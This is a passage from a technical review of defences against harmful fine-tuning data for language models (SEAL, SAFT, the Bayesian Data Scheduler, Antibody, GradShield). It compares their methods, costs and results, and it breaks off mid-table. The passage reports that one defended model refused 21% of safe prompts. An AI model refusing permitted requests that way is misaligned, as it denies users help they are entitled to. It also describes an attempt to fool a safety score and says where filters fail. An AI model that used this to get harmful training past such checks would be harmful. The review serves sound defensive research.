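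SEAL's settings also kept the penalty weak. In the experiments with the two larger models, γ started at zero and rose by 0.02 or 0.03 per pass for two or three passes, so it stayed below 0.1. The safe data therefore had more than nine tenths of the nominal weight in the main copy's updates. SEAL probably ranked customer samples roughly by how poorly each one fits a model trained almost entirely on safe data.

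Once the weights are ready, SEAL ranks the samples by weight and keeps a set percentage from the top, usually 80% in the experiments. Ordinary fine-tuning then counts every remaining sample equally. In a file of 112,000 samples, the sample ranked 89,600th counts as much as the first, and the 89,601st is dropped. The upper level optimises a model trained with continuous weights, but the provider trains a different model on an unweighted subset. The bilevel objective does not guarantee that this subset is the best one of its size.

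### SEAL's win rates

For their main experiments, Shen and colleagues combined 90,000 ordinary instructions and answers from the public dataset SlimOrca with 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Merlinite 7B (a relative of the open model Mistral 7B) and Pythia 2.8B.

GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on the whole file. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model being tested, so 50 means no difference. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless conversations (HH), from SlimOrca, which represents the customer's task, and from HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful instructions.

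SEAL's baselines were random selection, DSIR and SafeInstr. DSIR selects samples whose word patterns resemble those of the safe data, while SafeInstr adds a small number of safety examples without removing any data.

| Method | Llama 3: HH | Llama 3: SlimOrca | Llama 3: HEx-PHI | Merlinite: HH | Merlinite: SlimOrca | Merlinite: HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 50.8 | 50.8 | 56.3 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
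| DSIR | 57.6 | 55.8 | 54.0 | 62.3 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| SafeInstr | 58.0 | 54.2 | 64.5 | 64.4 | 53.6 | 62.9 |
| SEAL | 60.2 | 53.9 | 69.3 | 76.7 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| SEAL and SafeInstr | 67.2 | 53.9 | 77.3 | 76.4 | 53.8 | 64.9 |

SEAL beat random selection by 8.5 percentage points on Llama 3 and 9.7 on Merlinite, averaged over the three sets of prompts. These are the two figures in the paper's abstract. The gain on Pythia was smaller, at about 5 points, and on HEx-PHI random selection scored slightly higher there, 55.5 against 54.5. Shen and colleagues suggest that more capable models learn better rankings. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 on ordinary instructions with no harmful data, keeping 90% of them. SEAL's average win rate in that test was 51.5, against 50.8 for random selection.

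A win rate is a looser measure than a harmful score because GPT-4 can prefer one refusal to another for being more helpful or better written. The win rates therefore don't measure how many answers were unsafe. They also come without a margin of error. Random selection won 60% of the HH comparisons on Merlinite, even though removing samples at random leaves the harmful share about the same, so differences of this size can arise without any detection of harm.

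The choice of safe data matters even more. SEAL's "safe" set in these experiments was another 112,000 samples from SlimOrca, the source of the benign part of the user dataset, rather than a collection of refusals. A ranking could therefore succeed by scoring samples on their resemblance to SlimOrca, without measuring harm at all. A real provider would rarely have a large safe dataset that matches a customer's benign data so closely.

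An additional experiment in the published version, using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, supports the same conclusion. The comparison model was trained on the safe data and the full user dataset. When half of the user dataset was harmful, training on the safe data alone reached an average win rate of 58.0, and adding the samples SEAL had selected raised it to 59.0. When 10% was harmful, the figures were 52.0 and 53.7. The selected samples added only one or two points over discarding the whole user dataset. They might add much more if the model could learn something from the user dataset that it could not learn from the safe data.

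### The cost of learning a ranking

SAFT runs every sample through the model once and performs a matrix decomposition. SEAL has to train a model before the real fine-tuning begins, and Shen and colleagues reduce this computation by ranking the samples with a smaller model. They learned rankings with Pythia 2.8B and with Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned Merlinite 7B on the selected samples. The safety column below gives the average gain in win rate on HH and HEX-PHI over fine-tuning on the whole file, and the task column gives the gain on SlimOrca.

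| Selection | Hours to learn the ranking | Hours to fine-tune | Safety gain (points) | Task gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16 | – | – |
| SEAL with Pythia, keep 20% | 14 | 3 | 14.5 | 4.7 |
| SEAL with Phi-3, keep 20% | 20 | 3 | 14.2 | 3.3 |
| SEAL with Pythia, keep 80% | 14 | 13 | 15.7 | 4.8 |
| SEAL with Phi-3, keep 80% | 20 | 13 | 19.1 | 5.8 |
| Random, keep 20% | – | 3 | 15.2 | 2.9 |
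| Random, keep 80% | – | 13 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Rankings from both small models worked for the larger one, and the fastest version of SEAL took 17 hours, one hour more than ordinary fine-tuning. But when the provider kept only 20% of the data, random selection was at least as safe and took three hours. Training on so little data probably leaves the model close to its aligned starting point, whichever samples are kept. SEAL's ranking clearly improved safety only when the provider kept most of the file, gaining 15.7 or 19.1 points compared with 5.0 for random selection.

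SEAL stores one number per sample, so a provider can transfer the ranking to another model trained on the same file, but not to the next customer's file. Shen and colleagues call the selection a one-time effort because all later fine-tuning on the same dataset can use it. That suits a company that trains several models on one large collection, but a service with thousands of customers, each with a different file, would have to learn a new ranking nearly every time.

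### What a hard cut offers

A hard cut, like screening, leaves the provider with an ordinary dataset and needs no change to the fine-tuning. Choi and colleagues stress that their score is easy to interpret and implement, and suggest that fine-tuning services could add SAFT as an automatic filter on uploads. They tested SAFT only for fine-tuning on example answers, and leave open how it would work for methods that learn from preferences between answers.

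Removing samples leaves an ordinary dataset, which is also easy to combine with other defences. Adding safety examples to the samples SEAL kept raised Llama 3's win rate on HEx-PHI from 69.3 to 77.3, with no loss on the customer's task. Because removal happens before training, the provider can reuse the selected data in any number of runs, whereas weights that change during training are specific to one run.

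The provider can also make the cut stricter directly, by keeping a smaller percentage of the data with SEAL or lowering τ with SAFT. In one test, lowering τ reduced the harmful score at a 30% share from 29.6 to 26.3 but discarded more than half of the data. The helpfulness measure hardly changed, which is reassuring for a chat model that could already answer such questions. But a customer teaching a model an unfamiliar task might well notice the loss of half the file.

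*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) also supports a cut, even though its method, Safety Optimal Transport, learns weights. The method raises the weights of samples whose embeddings lie close to a few dozen verified examples of the customer's task and lowers the weights of those close to a public collection of harmful data. It then removes the lowest-ranked samples because of the drawback of soft weighting described earlier, that small gradients from severely harmful samples might accumulate over training.

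The samples that remain keep individual weights, so the method nominally combines hard selection with soft weighting, but these final weights are almost equal. The learned weights $w_i$ sum to one over the whole file, so each is very small, and the final weights are proportional to $\exp(w_i)$. In a file of 1,000 samples, an average sample has $w_i$ = 0.001, and one with ten times that weight has $w_i$ = 0.01. Their exponentials are 1.001 and 1.010, a difference of less than 1%. Unless the learned weights are concentrated on very few samples, nearly all of the protection must come from the cut.

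## The case for learned weights

SEAL learns a continuous weight for every sample, but uses the weights only to decide which samples to drop. The Bayesian Data Scheduler, which Hu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, applies its learned weights during training. Every sample stays in the dataset, its weight changes throughout the run, and the customer receives the model that run produces.

### Weights as unknowns

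Hu and colleagues assume that each sample in the user dataset has an unlabelled safety property, which they represent by an adjustable number $\omega_i$. The softmax function used in SEAL turns these numbers into positive weights $\sigma_i(\omega)$ that add up to one.

Bayesian inference is a way of working out how plausible each possible value of an unknown quantity is, given some data. Statisticians call the result the posterior. In this case the unknowns are the numbers ω and the model's parameters θ, and the data are the user dataset and the alignment dataset. The posterior is proportional to a product of four factors:

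$$p(\theta, \omega \mid D_{\text{user}}, D_{\text{safe}}) \propto p(D_{\text{safe}} \mid \theta) \cdot p(D_{\text{user}} \mid \theta, \omega) \cdot p(D_{\text{user}} \mid \omega)^{-1} \cdot p(\theta, \omega).$$

The first factor is large when the model gives the safe answers in the alignment dataset a high probability. The second is large when the model fits the user dataset, with each sample counted by its weight. The third divides by how well a model fitted without regard to safety could match the same weighted data. The last is the prior, the belief held before seeing any data. Hu and colleagues assume nothing about the weights, so every $\omega_i$ starts at 0.1 and can move freely.

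Each of the first three factors is an exponential of a sum of losses, so taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k} \ell(\theta; z_k^{\text{safe}}) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i(\omega) \big( \ell(\theta; z_i) - \ell(\hat{\theta}; z_i) \big) + \log p(\theta, \omega) + \text{constant}.$$

Here $\hat{\theta}$ corresponds to SEAL's auxiliary copy, and Hu and colleagues treat its loss as zero, so the loss term drops out. A combination of model and weights is then likely if it has a low loss on the alignment dataset and a low weighted loss on the user dataset.

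It is not feasible to compute this posterior exactly for a language model. The scheduler instead uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with a little random noise ε in every step. It first updates the model and then the weights, with step size η:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{2} \nabla_{\theta} \Big[ \sum_{k} \ell(\theta; z_k^{\text{safe}}) + \sum_{i} \sigma_i(\omega) \, \ell(\theta; z_i) \Big] + \sqrt{\eta} \, \epsilon,$$

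$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \frac{\eta}{2} \nabla_{\omega} \Big[ \sum_{i} \sigma_i(\omega) \, \ell(\theta; z_i) \Big] + \sqrt{\eta} \, \epsilon.$$

(The formulas leave out the prior. In practice each step uses a small batch from each dataset and scales it up to stand for the whole.)

Apart from the noise and some constants, these updates are the same as those in SEAL's memory-saving version, so the Bayesian derivation leads to nearly the same algorithm. In practice, Hu and colleagues use it differently. Their alignment dataset consists of refusals and other safe answers to harmful prompts, whereas SEAL's main experiments used ordinary instructions. They also keep the model trained with the weights as the final model, rather than fine-tuning again on a subset.

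Because the softmax weights add up to one, the formula as written gives the whole user dataset only as much weight as a single alignment sample. The models in the experiments learned their tasks well, so the code presumably rescales the weights.

Hu and colleagues cite a theorem that noisy updates of this kind eventually produce true samples from the posterior, provided that the shape of the loss meets certain conditions, the step size is small and there are enough steps. Their standard run has 2,000 steps (20 passes over 1,000 samples in batches of ten), which is very few for a model with billions of parameters, and it uses a variant of the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient steps. The final weights are therefore probably not posterior samples in the strict sense. The method can still work, because the two updates make sense without the theorem.

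### Why a badly fitted sample loses weight

The alignment dataset teaches the model to refuse dangerous questions. The probabilities of all possible answers to a question add up to one, so as refusals become more likely, working instructions for poisoning someone become less likely. The loss on a sample containing such instructions is therefore high. A film review labelled "positive" does not conflict with anything in the alignment dataset, and the model soon fits it well.

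The weight update uses this difference in loss. Working out the gradient of the softmax gives, up to a constant, the change in each $\omega_i$:

$$\Delta \omega_i = -\sigma_i(\omega) \, \big( \ell(\theta; z_i) - \bar{\ell} \, \big), \qquad \bar{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \sigma_k(\omega) \, \ell(\theta; z_k).$$

The reference point $\bar{\ell}$ is the weighted mean loss of the file. Samples with losses below the mean gain weight, and those with losses above it lose weight. In an invented file of three film reviews with losses of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 and one harmful sample with a loss of 2.2, all weighted equally at 0.25, the mean loss is 1.0.

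| Sample | Loss | Loss minus mean | Change in ω | Weight after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Film review | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.125 | 0.279 |
| 2. Film review | 0.7 | −0.3 | +0.075 | 0.266 |
| 3. Film review | 0.6 | −0.4 | +0.1 | 0.272 |
| 4. Poisoning question with instructions | 2.2 | +1.2 | −0.3 | 0.183 |

With the new weights, the mean loss falls to 0.89, even though the model has not changed. A second step with the same losses would lower the harmful sample's weight to 0.14.

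The model and the weights also reinforce each other. A harmful sample with a low weight hardly affects the model, so its loss stays high and its weight keeps falling. The model trains mostly on the reviews, so their losses fall further. The same loop could favor the harmful samples if the model learned them before their weights dropped. Hu and colleagues prove, for a simpler version without the softmax, that errors in the weights matter more the earlier in training they occur.

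The softmax is essential. If the training used each $\omega_i$ directly as a weight, the change would be minus the loss, which is never positive. All the weights would fall, including those of the reviews, and the model would learn almost nothing from the customer's data. In a test of that variant, accuracy on film reviews was zero.

Like SEAL's memory-saving version, the update can mistake a difficult sample for a harmful one. The mean keeps falling as the harmful sample loses weight, and in the example it would eventually drop below 0.7. The second review would then start to lose weight, though nothing is wrong with it. If the losses stayed fixed, all the weight would end up on the sample with the lowest loss. Real losses change as the model learns, which works against this but does not remove the risk.

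### Weighting samples the scheduler has not seen

In the basic version, as in SEAL, the weights belong to one particular file. Hu and colleagues therefore built a second version, in which a small neural network with parameters φ reads a sample and outputs its number:

$$\omega_i = \mathcal{N}_{\phi}(z_i).$$

The network is a language model with 125 million parameters and an extra output layer. It is trained on the same objective as before, but the gradient changes φ instead of the individual numbers. After training, it can weight a new sample in a single pass.

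They trained this network on a mixture of film reviews and harmful samples, then tested it on three files, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B each time. On the training file, the harmful score was 1.7, compared with 1.2 for the basic version. On unseen film reviews, it was 2.5. On news articles, which the model was learning to sort by topic, the harmful score was 2.8, and accuracy was 89.2%, about the same as with weights learned on the news file itself.

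For a service with many customers, this is the main advantage over a stored ranking, because the provider could apply one trained network to the next customer's file. The evidence is still narrow, because all the harmful samples in the standard set-up come from BeaverTails. Moving from film reviews to news therefore changed the benign task but apparently not the kind of harm the network had to detect.

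### What the scheduler achieved

The main experiments used the film-review task described earlier, with an alignment dataset of 1,000 samples. The baselines included Booster and Lisa, which alternates between training on the alignment dataset and the user dataset. The table gives harmful scores.

| Harmful share of the user dataset | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
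| No defence | 1.3 | 33.7 | 61.7 | – | – | – |
| Lisa | 0.9 | 23.7 | 39.1 | – | – | – |
| Booster | 1.9 | 8.3 | 25.5 | 40.6 | 77.2 | 75.9 |
| Bayesian Data Scheduler | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

When more than 20% of the fine-tuning samples were harmful, Hu and colleagues compared the scheduler with Booster alone. Even when all the samples were harmful, the scheduler's score was only 1.8, but they enlarged the alignment dataset to 5,000 samples for that test.

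Fine-tuning accuracy stayed between 92% and 94% at every harmful share up to 90%. On the clean dataset it was 93.8%, compared with 81.5% with no defence. Hu and colleagues think the scheduler avoids the loss of adaptability mentioned earlier because it trains on refusals and the task at the same time. However, accuracy on film reviews is not a demanding measure. At a harmful share of 90%, the file contains only 100 reviews and the model still reached 92.9%, so a method could lose most of the benign data in this task without any visible effect.

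With a harmful share of 10%, the scheduler's harmful score was 1.1 for sorting news and slightly higher on two harder tasks, at 2.0 for school mathematics (GSM8K) and 2.3 for general instructions (AlpacaEval). Accuracy was higher than with any other method on all three tasks. On mathematics, for instance, it was 18.3%, compared with 17.1% for Booster and 15.2% with no defence. The scheduler also kept the harmful score at about 1 on two other open models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, and on files of up to 10,000 samples.

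The choice of data may have made detection easier than it would be in practice. *Antibody* reports that the BeaverTails subsets commonly used in this research overlap, so some prompts appear in more than one of the alignment, attack and test sets. Hu and colleagues largely follow this older set-up. If their user dataset contained prompts that the model was simultaneously learning to refuse, those samples would have had unusually high loss, making their weights easier to lower.

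Overlap probably does not explain the whole result, because the scheduler also did well with harmful samples from other collections. When 10% or 30% of the file came from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the harmful score was below 1. With the same shares from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, it was below 2. Booster scored between 18 and 28 in the same tests.

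A model with a low harmful score can also be too cautious. Hu and colleagues used XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, to test a model trained with the scheduler. The model refused 21% of the safe prompts outright, including a question about the best way to poison someone in the video game *The Witcher 3*. The researchers attribute such refusals to the base model's limited understanding of language. Training on refusals throughout the run could also contribute, but without a figure for an undefended model, the two causes cannot be separated.

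### What the scheduler costs

Hu and colleagues measured a training time of 0.64 hours for twenty passes, compared with 0.61 hours for ordinary fine-tuning. Memory use was almost the same, at about 25 gigabytes. They explain that updating the weights takes only a few simple operations on losses that the training computes anyway. But their explanation doesn't cover the batch of alignment data that each step also trains on, which should add far more than 5% to the time unless the baseline includes it too.

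They also report that the scheduler trains three times as fast as Booster and needs less than half the memory. This comparison is misleading for a fine-tuning service, because Booster's extra work takes place before fine-tuning and serves every later customer, while the scheduler's extra work, however small, is repeated for every file. *Antibody* reports that fine-tuning a model prepared with Booster took exactly as long as fine-tuning an undefended one.

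### Antibody: preparing the model first

The scheduler relies on the model developing a high loss on harmful samples while it is already training on them. *Antibody*, by a group at Monash University, describes a method that prepares the model for weighting before any customer data arrives. This preparation requires a harmful dataset as well as an alignment dataset, so the provider loses one advantage of the scheduler, which needs no examples of harmful answers.

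The preparation adds two terms to ordinary safety training. One measures how much the model could lower its loss on the harmful dataset by moving a short distance ρ from its current parameters:

$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\|\phi - \theta\| \le \rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi).$$

If this difference is small, the harmful loss is nearly flat around the model, and a harmful sample produces only a small gradient. The algorithm estimates the minimum by taking one step of harmful training. It adds only as much of this term as it needs to keep flattening the landscape, and none when safety training already flattens it. If the amount were constant, the update would be the same as Booster's.

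The Monash researchers measured the gradients and found that, after this preparation, harmful samples had smaller gradients than benign ones at the start of fine-tuning. After ordinary safety training, the harmful samples' gradients were still comparatively large. But even small gradients can add up over many steps, so the method also weights the training samples.

The other term protects those weights. The algorithm again takes one step of harmful training, which gives a slightly corrupted model $\theta_{\text{pert}}$, and then trains the original so that even the corrupted model would still refuse. The full objective before fine-tuning is

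$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda_t \, L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) + \lambda_{\text{refusal}} \, L_{\text{refusal}}(\theta_{\text{pert}}),$$

where $\lambda_t$ changes from step to step and $\lambda_{\text{refusal}}$ is fixed, at 0.05 in the experiments.

### Antibody's weights

During fine-tuning, Antibody compares two answers to the same prompt. For a sample with prompt $x_i$ and answer $y_i$, it asks how much more likely the model is to give that answer than a stock refusal $y_r$, such as "I cannot fulfill your request". The score is the logarithm of the ratio:

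$$r_i = \log \frac{\pi_{\theta}(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\theta}(y_r \mid x_i)}.$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta$ stands for the probability under the current model. A softmax over the *B* samples in the batch then gives the weights:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(r_i / \tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp(r_j / \tau)}.$$

The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights respond to differences in score. It is unrelated to SAFT's threshold, which Choi and colleagues also call τ. The experiments used τ = 1, batches of 16 and a pool of 100 refusals, from which the algorithm picked at random.

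Suppose a batch has three benign samples with scores of 2, 2 and 1, and a harmful one with a score of −2 because the model is more likely to refuse. Their weights are 0.42, 0.42, 0.15 and 0.008. Ordinary training would give each a weight of 0.25, so the harmful sample keeps about 3% of its usual influence. The benign sample with the lower score also loses some influence. If τ were 4, the harmful sample's weight would be about 0.12. The weights in a batch always add up to one, so a batch with only harmful samples would still have its full effect.

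The scheduler lowers the weight of a benign sample, such as a hard mathematics problem, if its loss is higher than that of the rest of the file. Antibody can keep the sample's score high because it also considers how likely a refusal would be, and a refusal is even less likely than the sample's own answer.

The scheduler stores a number for each sample and changes it gradually, so a weight reflects the whole run so far, while Antibody recalculates its weights for every batch and stores nothing. With Antibody, the weights of harmful samples therefore rise immediately if the model starts to drift towards compliance. The refusal term in the preparation is meant to prevent this.

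Antibody's weights need no separate training run for each file, and they separate harmful samples from benign ones more clearly as the model learns, whereas SEAL's ranking stays the same throughout fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, harmful samples tended to score lower than benign ones. Afterwards the gap was much wider, because the benign answers had become more likely and the harmful ones had not. The same happened in a test with 100 harmful samples from a different source, the collection Qi and colleagues used in their attacks.

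### What Antibody achieved

The Monash researchers built alignment, attack and test sets that do not overlap. They used 1,000 samples per task (700 for AlpacaEval) and a harmful share of 20%. Each cell below gives the harmful score for Llama 2 7B, followed by fine-tuning accuracy. For AlpacaEval, accuracy is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference answer.

| Method | Film reviews | News | Mathematics | AlpacaEval |
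|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 36.3 / 92.7 | 34.6 / 85.4 | 23.9 / 10.9 | 39.5 / 61.4 |
| Lisa | 22.9 / 92.5 | 20.9 / 84.5 | 5.9 / 9.2 | 11.4 / 57.6 |
| Booster | 14.3 / 92.6 | 15.9 / 86.7 | 9.1 / 16.3 | 36.9 / 65.2 |
| Antibody | 1.5 / 93.6 | 1.2 / 87.3 | 1.2 / 15.1 | 24.2 / 58.1 |

Antibody had the lowest harmful scores on the first three tasks by a clear margin. On mathematics, its score stayed between 0.9 and 1.3 at every share of harmful data from 0% to 25%.

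AlpacaEval is the exception. Almost a quarter of the answers were still unsafe, about twice as many as with Lisa, and accuracy was lower than with no defence. This is also the task closest to an ordinary chat assistant, where benign and harmful samples look most alike. The result comes from a single run with 100 passes through the data instead of 20, which gives harmful samples more time to take effect. The score may be another cause. As written, it compares the probability of a whole answer with that of a short refusal. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, so benign answers could lose weight just for being long.

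In a test on mathematics that added the defence's components one at a time, the harmful score fell from 23.9 with no defence to 13.0 with the flatness term alone. Adding the weights cut the score by about two thirds, to 4.4, and adding the refusal term lowered it to 1.2. The weights also reduced accuracy from 16.0% to 13.8%, but the refusal term raised it to 15.1%.

A provider could also combine two older methods, preparing the model with Booster and then fine-tuning it with Lisa. On Llama 2, this combination was almost as safe as Antibody, with an average harmful score of 1.8 compared with 1.3 over the three tasks other than AlpacaEval. Antibody's main advantage was accuracy, which was almost three percentage points higher on average. On Gemma 2 9B, the combination was safer, largely because Antibody had a harmful score of 11.3 on film reviews.

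Preparing the model took 5.8 hours, compared with one hour for ordinary safety training, but the provider does this only once. Fine-tuning took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26, because the model also has to assess a refusal for every sample. *Antibody* calls this increase marginal in one place and lists it among the method's main limitations in another. The increase is substantial, because it adds more than three quarters of the original fine-tuning time for every customer. The defence also weakens when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is ten times the usual value.

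### Weights on tokens and on safe data

Other recent methods weight something other than whole customer samples. Star-DSS (2025), which *Antibody* cites as related work, uses a moderation model to produce a signal for each token (a word or part of a word). A long answer can contain a few dangerous sentences among many harmless ones, and a single weight for the whole sample can't separate them. VAA, also from 2025, gives more weight during safety training to the provider's alignment samples that it identifies as most vulnerable to later fine-tuning.

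### Two arguments against filtering

Hu and colleagues give two reasons for preferring weights to filters, and neither depends on the details of their own method.

They argue that a provider has no good way to choose a threshold. The right ratio depends on the share of harmful data, which the provider doesn't know. *Antibody* raises the same objection. A value threshold is hard to tune because it can lie anywhere in a wide, continuous range.

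With learned weights, the provider doesn't have to choose a cut-off. The scheduler raises or lowers a sample's weight by comparing its loss with the weighted mean loss, which depends on the file and the model. A sample with a loss of 0.9 gains weight in a file with a mean of 1.0 and loses weight in one with a mean of 0.6. This mean also changes during training, whereas SAFT and SEAL select data before fine-tuning begins. The provider still has to choose other settings, such as the scheduler's prior or Antibody's temperature, which can affect the results.

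They argue that continuous weights reduce the effect of both false positives and false negatives, as in the five-sample example earlier, and that this helps most with ambiguous samples. A learned weight can also rise again if the scheduler lowers it early on for a benign sample. If the model later learns to fit that sample, the sample's loss can drop below the mean, and its weight will then increase. A filter that removed the sample would have excluded it from the rest of training.

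## Can either approach work without knowing how much data is harmful?

A ratio threshold can fail even when the ranking is perfect. Suppose a scoring method ranks every harmful sample above every benign one, and a provider always removes the top 20% of a 1,000-sample file.

| Harmful samples in the file | Harmful samples removed | Benign samples removed | Harmful share of the remaining 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
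| 50 (5%) | 50 | 150 | 0% |
| 200 (20%) | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| 250 (25%) | 200 | 0 | 6.3% |
| 500 (50%) | 200 | 0 | 37.5% |

The cut is exactly right only when 20% of the file is harmful. At 5%, the provider loses 150 of its 950 benign samples, which many tasks could tolerate. At 25%, only five percentage points above the cut, 6.3% of the remaining data is harmful. In the film-review experiment described earlier, a harmful share of 5% was enough to raise the harmful score from 1.3 to 21.9, so a provider that has to guess the share should guess high.

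A value threshold removes more samples when more of them are harmful, but the provider has to find the right value. SAFT's score, for example, is a squared distance between embeddings. In the simplified case used earlier, where the benign and harmful groups lie a distance *D* apart and the harmful share is *p*, benign samples score *p*²*D*² and harmful ones (1 − *p*)²*D*². A cut at *D*²/4 separates the groups perfectly whenever *p* is below 50%. The provider can therefore set the cut without knowing *p*, but only if it knows *D*, which depends on the model, the layer and the kind of text. If the groups in the next file are only half as far apart, every score falls to a quarter. With a harmful share of 20%, the harmful samples would then score 0.16*D*² and pass under the old cut.

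### How SAFT sets its threshold

Choi and colleagues choose τ using 100 labelled samples from outside the training data. They try 100 evenly spaced values across the range of these samples' scores and keep the one that works best. They also use the samples to choose how many directions, from one to four, the score should include.

Labels are a reasonable solution if the provider can get them. Labelling a hundred random samples from the customer's file would give a rough estimate of the harmful share, which a ratio threshold needs. If 30 of them were harmful, the true share would probably be between about 20% and 40%. Labelling works less well when the harmful share is small. If 1% of a large file is harmful, there is a 37% chance that a random hundred contains no harmful samples, which would leave the provider no harmful examples to tune on. A service with thousands of customers would also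 have to repeat the labelling for every file.

On the BeaverTails mixture with 30% harmful data, SAFT with a tuned threshold found 59% of the harmful samples, and 54% of the samples it removed were harmful. These figures imply that it removed about 980 of the 3,000 samples, close to the 900 that were harmful. About 370 harmful samples stayed in because the score ranked them too low, so knowing the exact harmful share would hardly have helped.

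The threshold was less stable when the score used more directions and separated the samples less well. By the same calculation, SAFT removed about 1,260 samples with 2 directions, 2,040 with 16 and 1,480 with 32, all from the same mixture. When the score separates samples poorly, many thresholds work about equally well on the labelled samples, so the chosen threshold can vary widely.

Choi and colleagues also tested thresholds above and below the tuned value. Raising τ by 5%, 7% or 20% removed fewer samples, and a larger fraction of those were harmful. Lowering τ enough to discard more than half of the data, instead of about a third, reduced the harmful score by only about three points, to 26.3. This suggests that τ does not have to be exact, at least on this dataset, but no setting in the sweep came close to making the model safe.

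A provider without labels for the customer's file would have to reuse a threshold tuned on other data. The test on Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations used such a threshold, and SAFT's advantage over random removal was much smaller there.

### How much leeway SEAL has

Shen and colleagues varied the percentage of data that SEAL keeps when fine-tuning Merlinite 7B. They report that the model stayed close to its original level of safety when SEAL kept anywhere from 20% to 80% of the file. At both ends of this range, the safety win rate was at least 14 points higher than after training on the whole file (see the earlier table on SEAL). They show the results in between only as a graph.

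This range is less reassuring because only 19.6% of the file's samples were potentially unsafe. Keeping 80% removes slightly more than that share, and every lower setting removes more still, so a perfect ranking would leave no harmful samples at any setting in the range. The sweep therefore shows only that a provider can safely remove more samples than necessary. Shen and colleagues themselves warn that keeping too much can break safety. If half of the file were harmful, keeping 80% would leave most of the harmful samples in, however good the ranking.

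The results at the lower end of the range are weak evidence about SEAL's ranking, because random selection was at least as safe when it kept only 20% of the data. They do suggest that a provider that knows nothing about the harmful share could use the crude strategy of training on very little data. So little data might be enough for a model that already does the task fairly well.

In the experiment with no harmful data, Shen and colleagues kept 90% of the file. On the customer's task, the model had a win rate of 49.8 against a model trained on everything, so the unnecessary cut barely reduced performance. They attribute the small loss to the smaller dataset. In both experiments, the percentage kept suited the share of harmful data, which the researchers knew in advance but a provider would not.

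### Finding the cut from the scores

Among filtering methods, GradShield responds most directly to this problem. It comes from Hu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and other institutions, a different group from the one behind the Bayesian Data Scheduler. Hu and colleagues agree with the objection to fixed thresholds and add that labelling a validation set for each customer is impractical. GradShield sets a threshold from the scores in the customer's file, then checks it by testing the model.

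The product of gradients described earlier stands in for an ideal score, $h_i^*$, which is how much safer the finished model would be without sample *i*. The Berkeley researchers prove that, for a small step size η and *n* training steps, this ideal score is approximately

$$h_i^* \approx \eta \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[ g\big(\nabla \ell(\theta; z_i)\big) \cdot \nabla S(\theta) \Big],$$

with an error of order *n*η². Here *S* is the safety measure from before and *g* is the training algorithm's rescaling of gradients. The average runs over the versions of the model that occur during training.

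The practical score skips the average and uses only the aligned model and one dangerous prompt. When the researchers repeated the calculation with ten different prompts, the scores from one prompt correlated at 0.92 with the average of the other nine. Because *S* counts a reply that begins with "I" as safe, they also tried to fool the score by starting every harmful answer with "I can help with this". After training on the filtered data, the model complied with 7% of harmful prompts, compared with 100% without the filter.

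To place the cut, GradShield fits two descriptions to the scores. One is a single normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The other is a mixture of two such curves. If the mixture fits much better, the algorithm assigns each sample to one of the two curves and cuts at the top of the lower group:

$$t = \begin{cases} \min\big(\max_{i \in A} h_i, \; \max_{i \in B} h_i\big) & \text{if } \log L_2 - \log L_1 > \alpha, \\ \mu + 2\sigma & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

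*A* and *B* are the two groups, $h_i$ is the practical score, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the likelihoods of the scores under one curve and under two curves, respectively. GradShield removes samples that score *t* or more.

To see why the second curve matters, suppose benign samples score around 0 and harmful ones around 8, each group with a standard deviation of 1.

| | 10% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|
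| Mean of all scores | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Standard deviation of all scores | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Cut with one curve | 6.0 | 12.2 |
| Cut with two curves | about 3 | about 3 |

With 10% harmful data, either cut removes nearly all the harmful samples. With 50%, the harmful samples raise the mean and widen the spread so much that the single-curve cut lies above practically every score, and the filter removes nothing. The two-curve cut stays near the top of the benign group because it does not depend on the size of each group.

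This works only if the two groups in the scores are the benign and the harmful samples. Two kinds of benign text could also produce two groups, and the filter would then remove the higher-scoring kind. The constant α is another hand-set threshold, and the paper gives no value for it. The choice of α matters because a mixture can always fit the scores at least as well as a single curve.

### Correcting the cut by testing the model

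GradShield's fitted threshold is only a first guess. After a model trained on the full dataset fails the safety test, GradShield sets the threshold and trains a new model on the samples that score below it.

If the new model is still unsafe, GradShield lowers the cut by fitting the curves again to the remaining samples. If the model is safe but does the customer's task badly, GradShield raises the cut. Each result narrows the range for the next cut, as in a binary search. If no model passes both tests within a set number of rounds, the service rejects the job.

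The researchers tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 samples and varying the share that were harmful. The benign samples were conversations with summaries, and the harmful ones were dangerous questions with compliant answers. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful questions that the model answered without using any phrase from a list of refusal phrases.

| Harmful share of the user dataset | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
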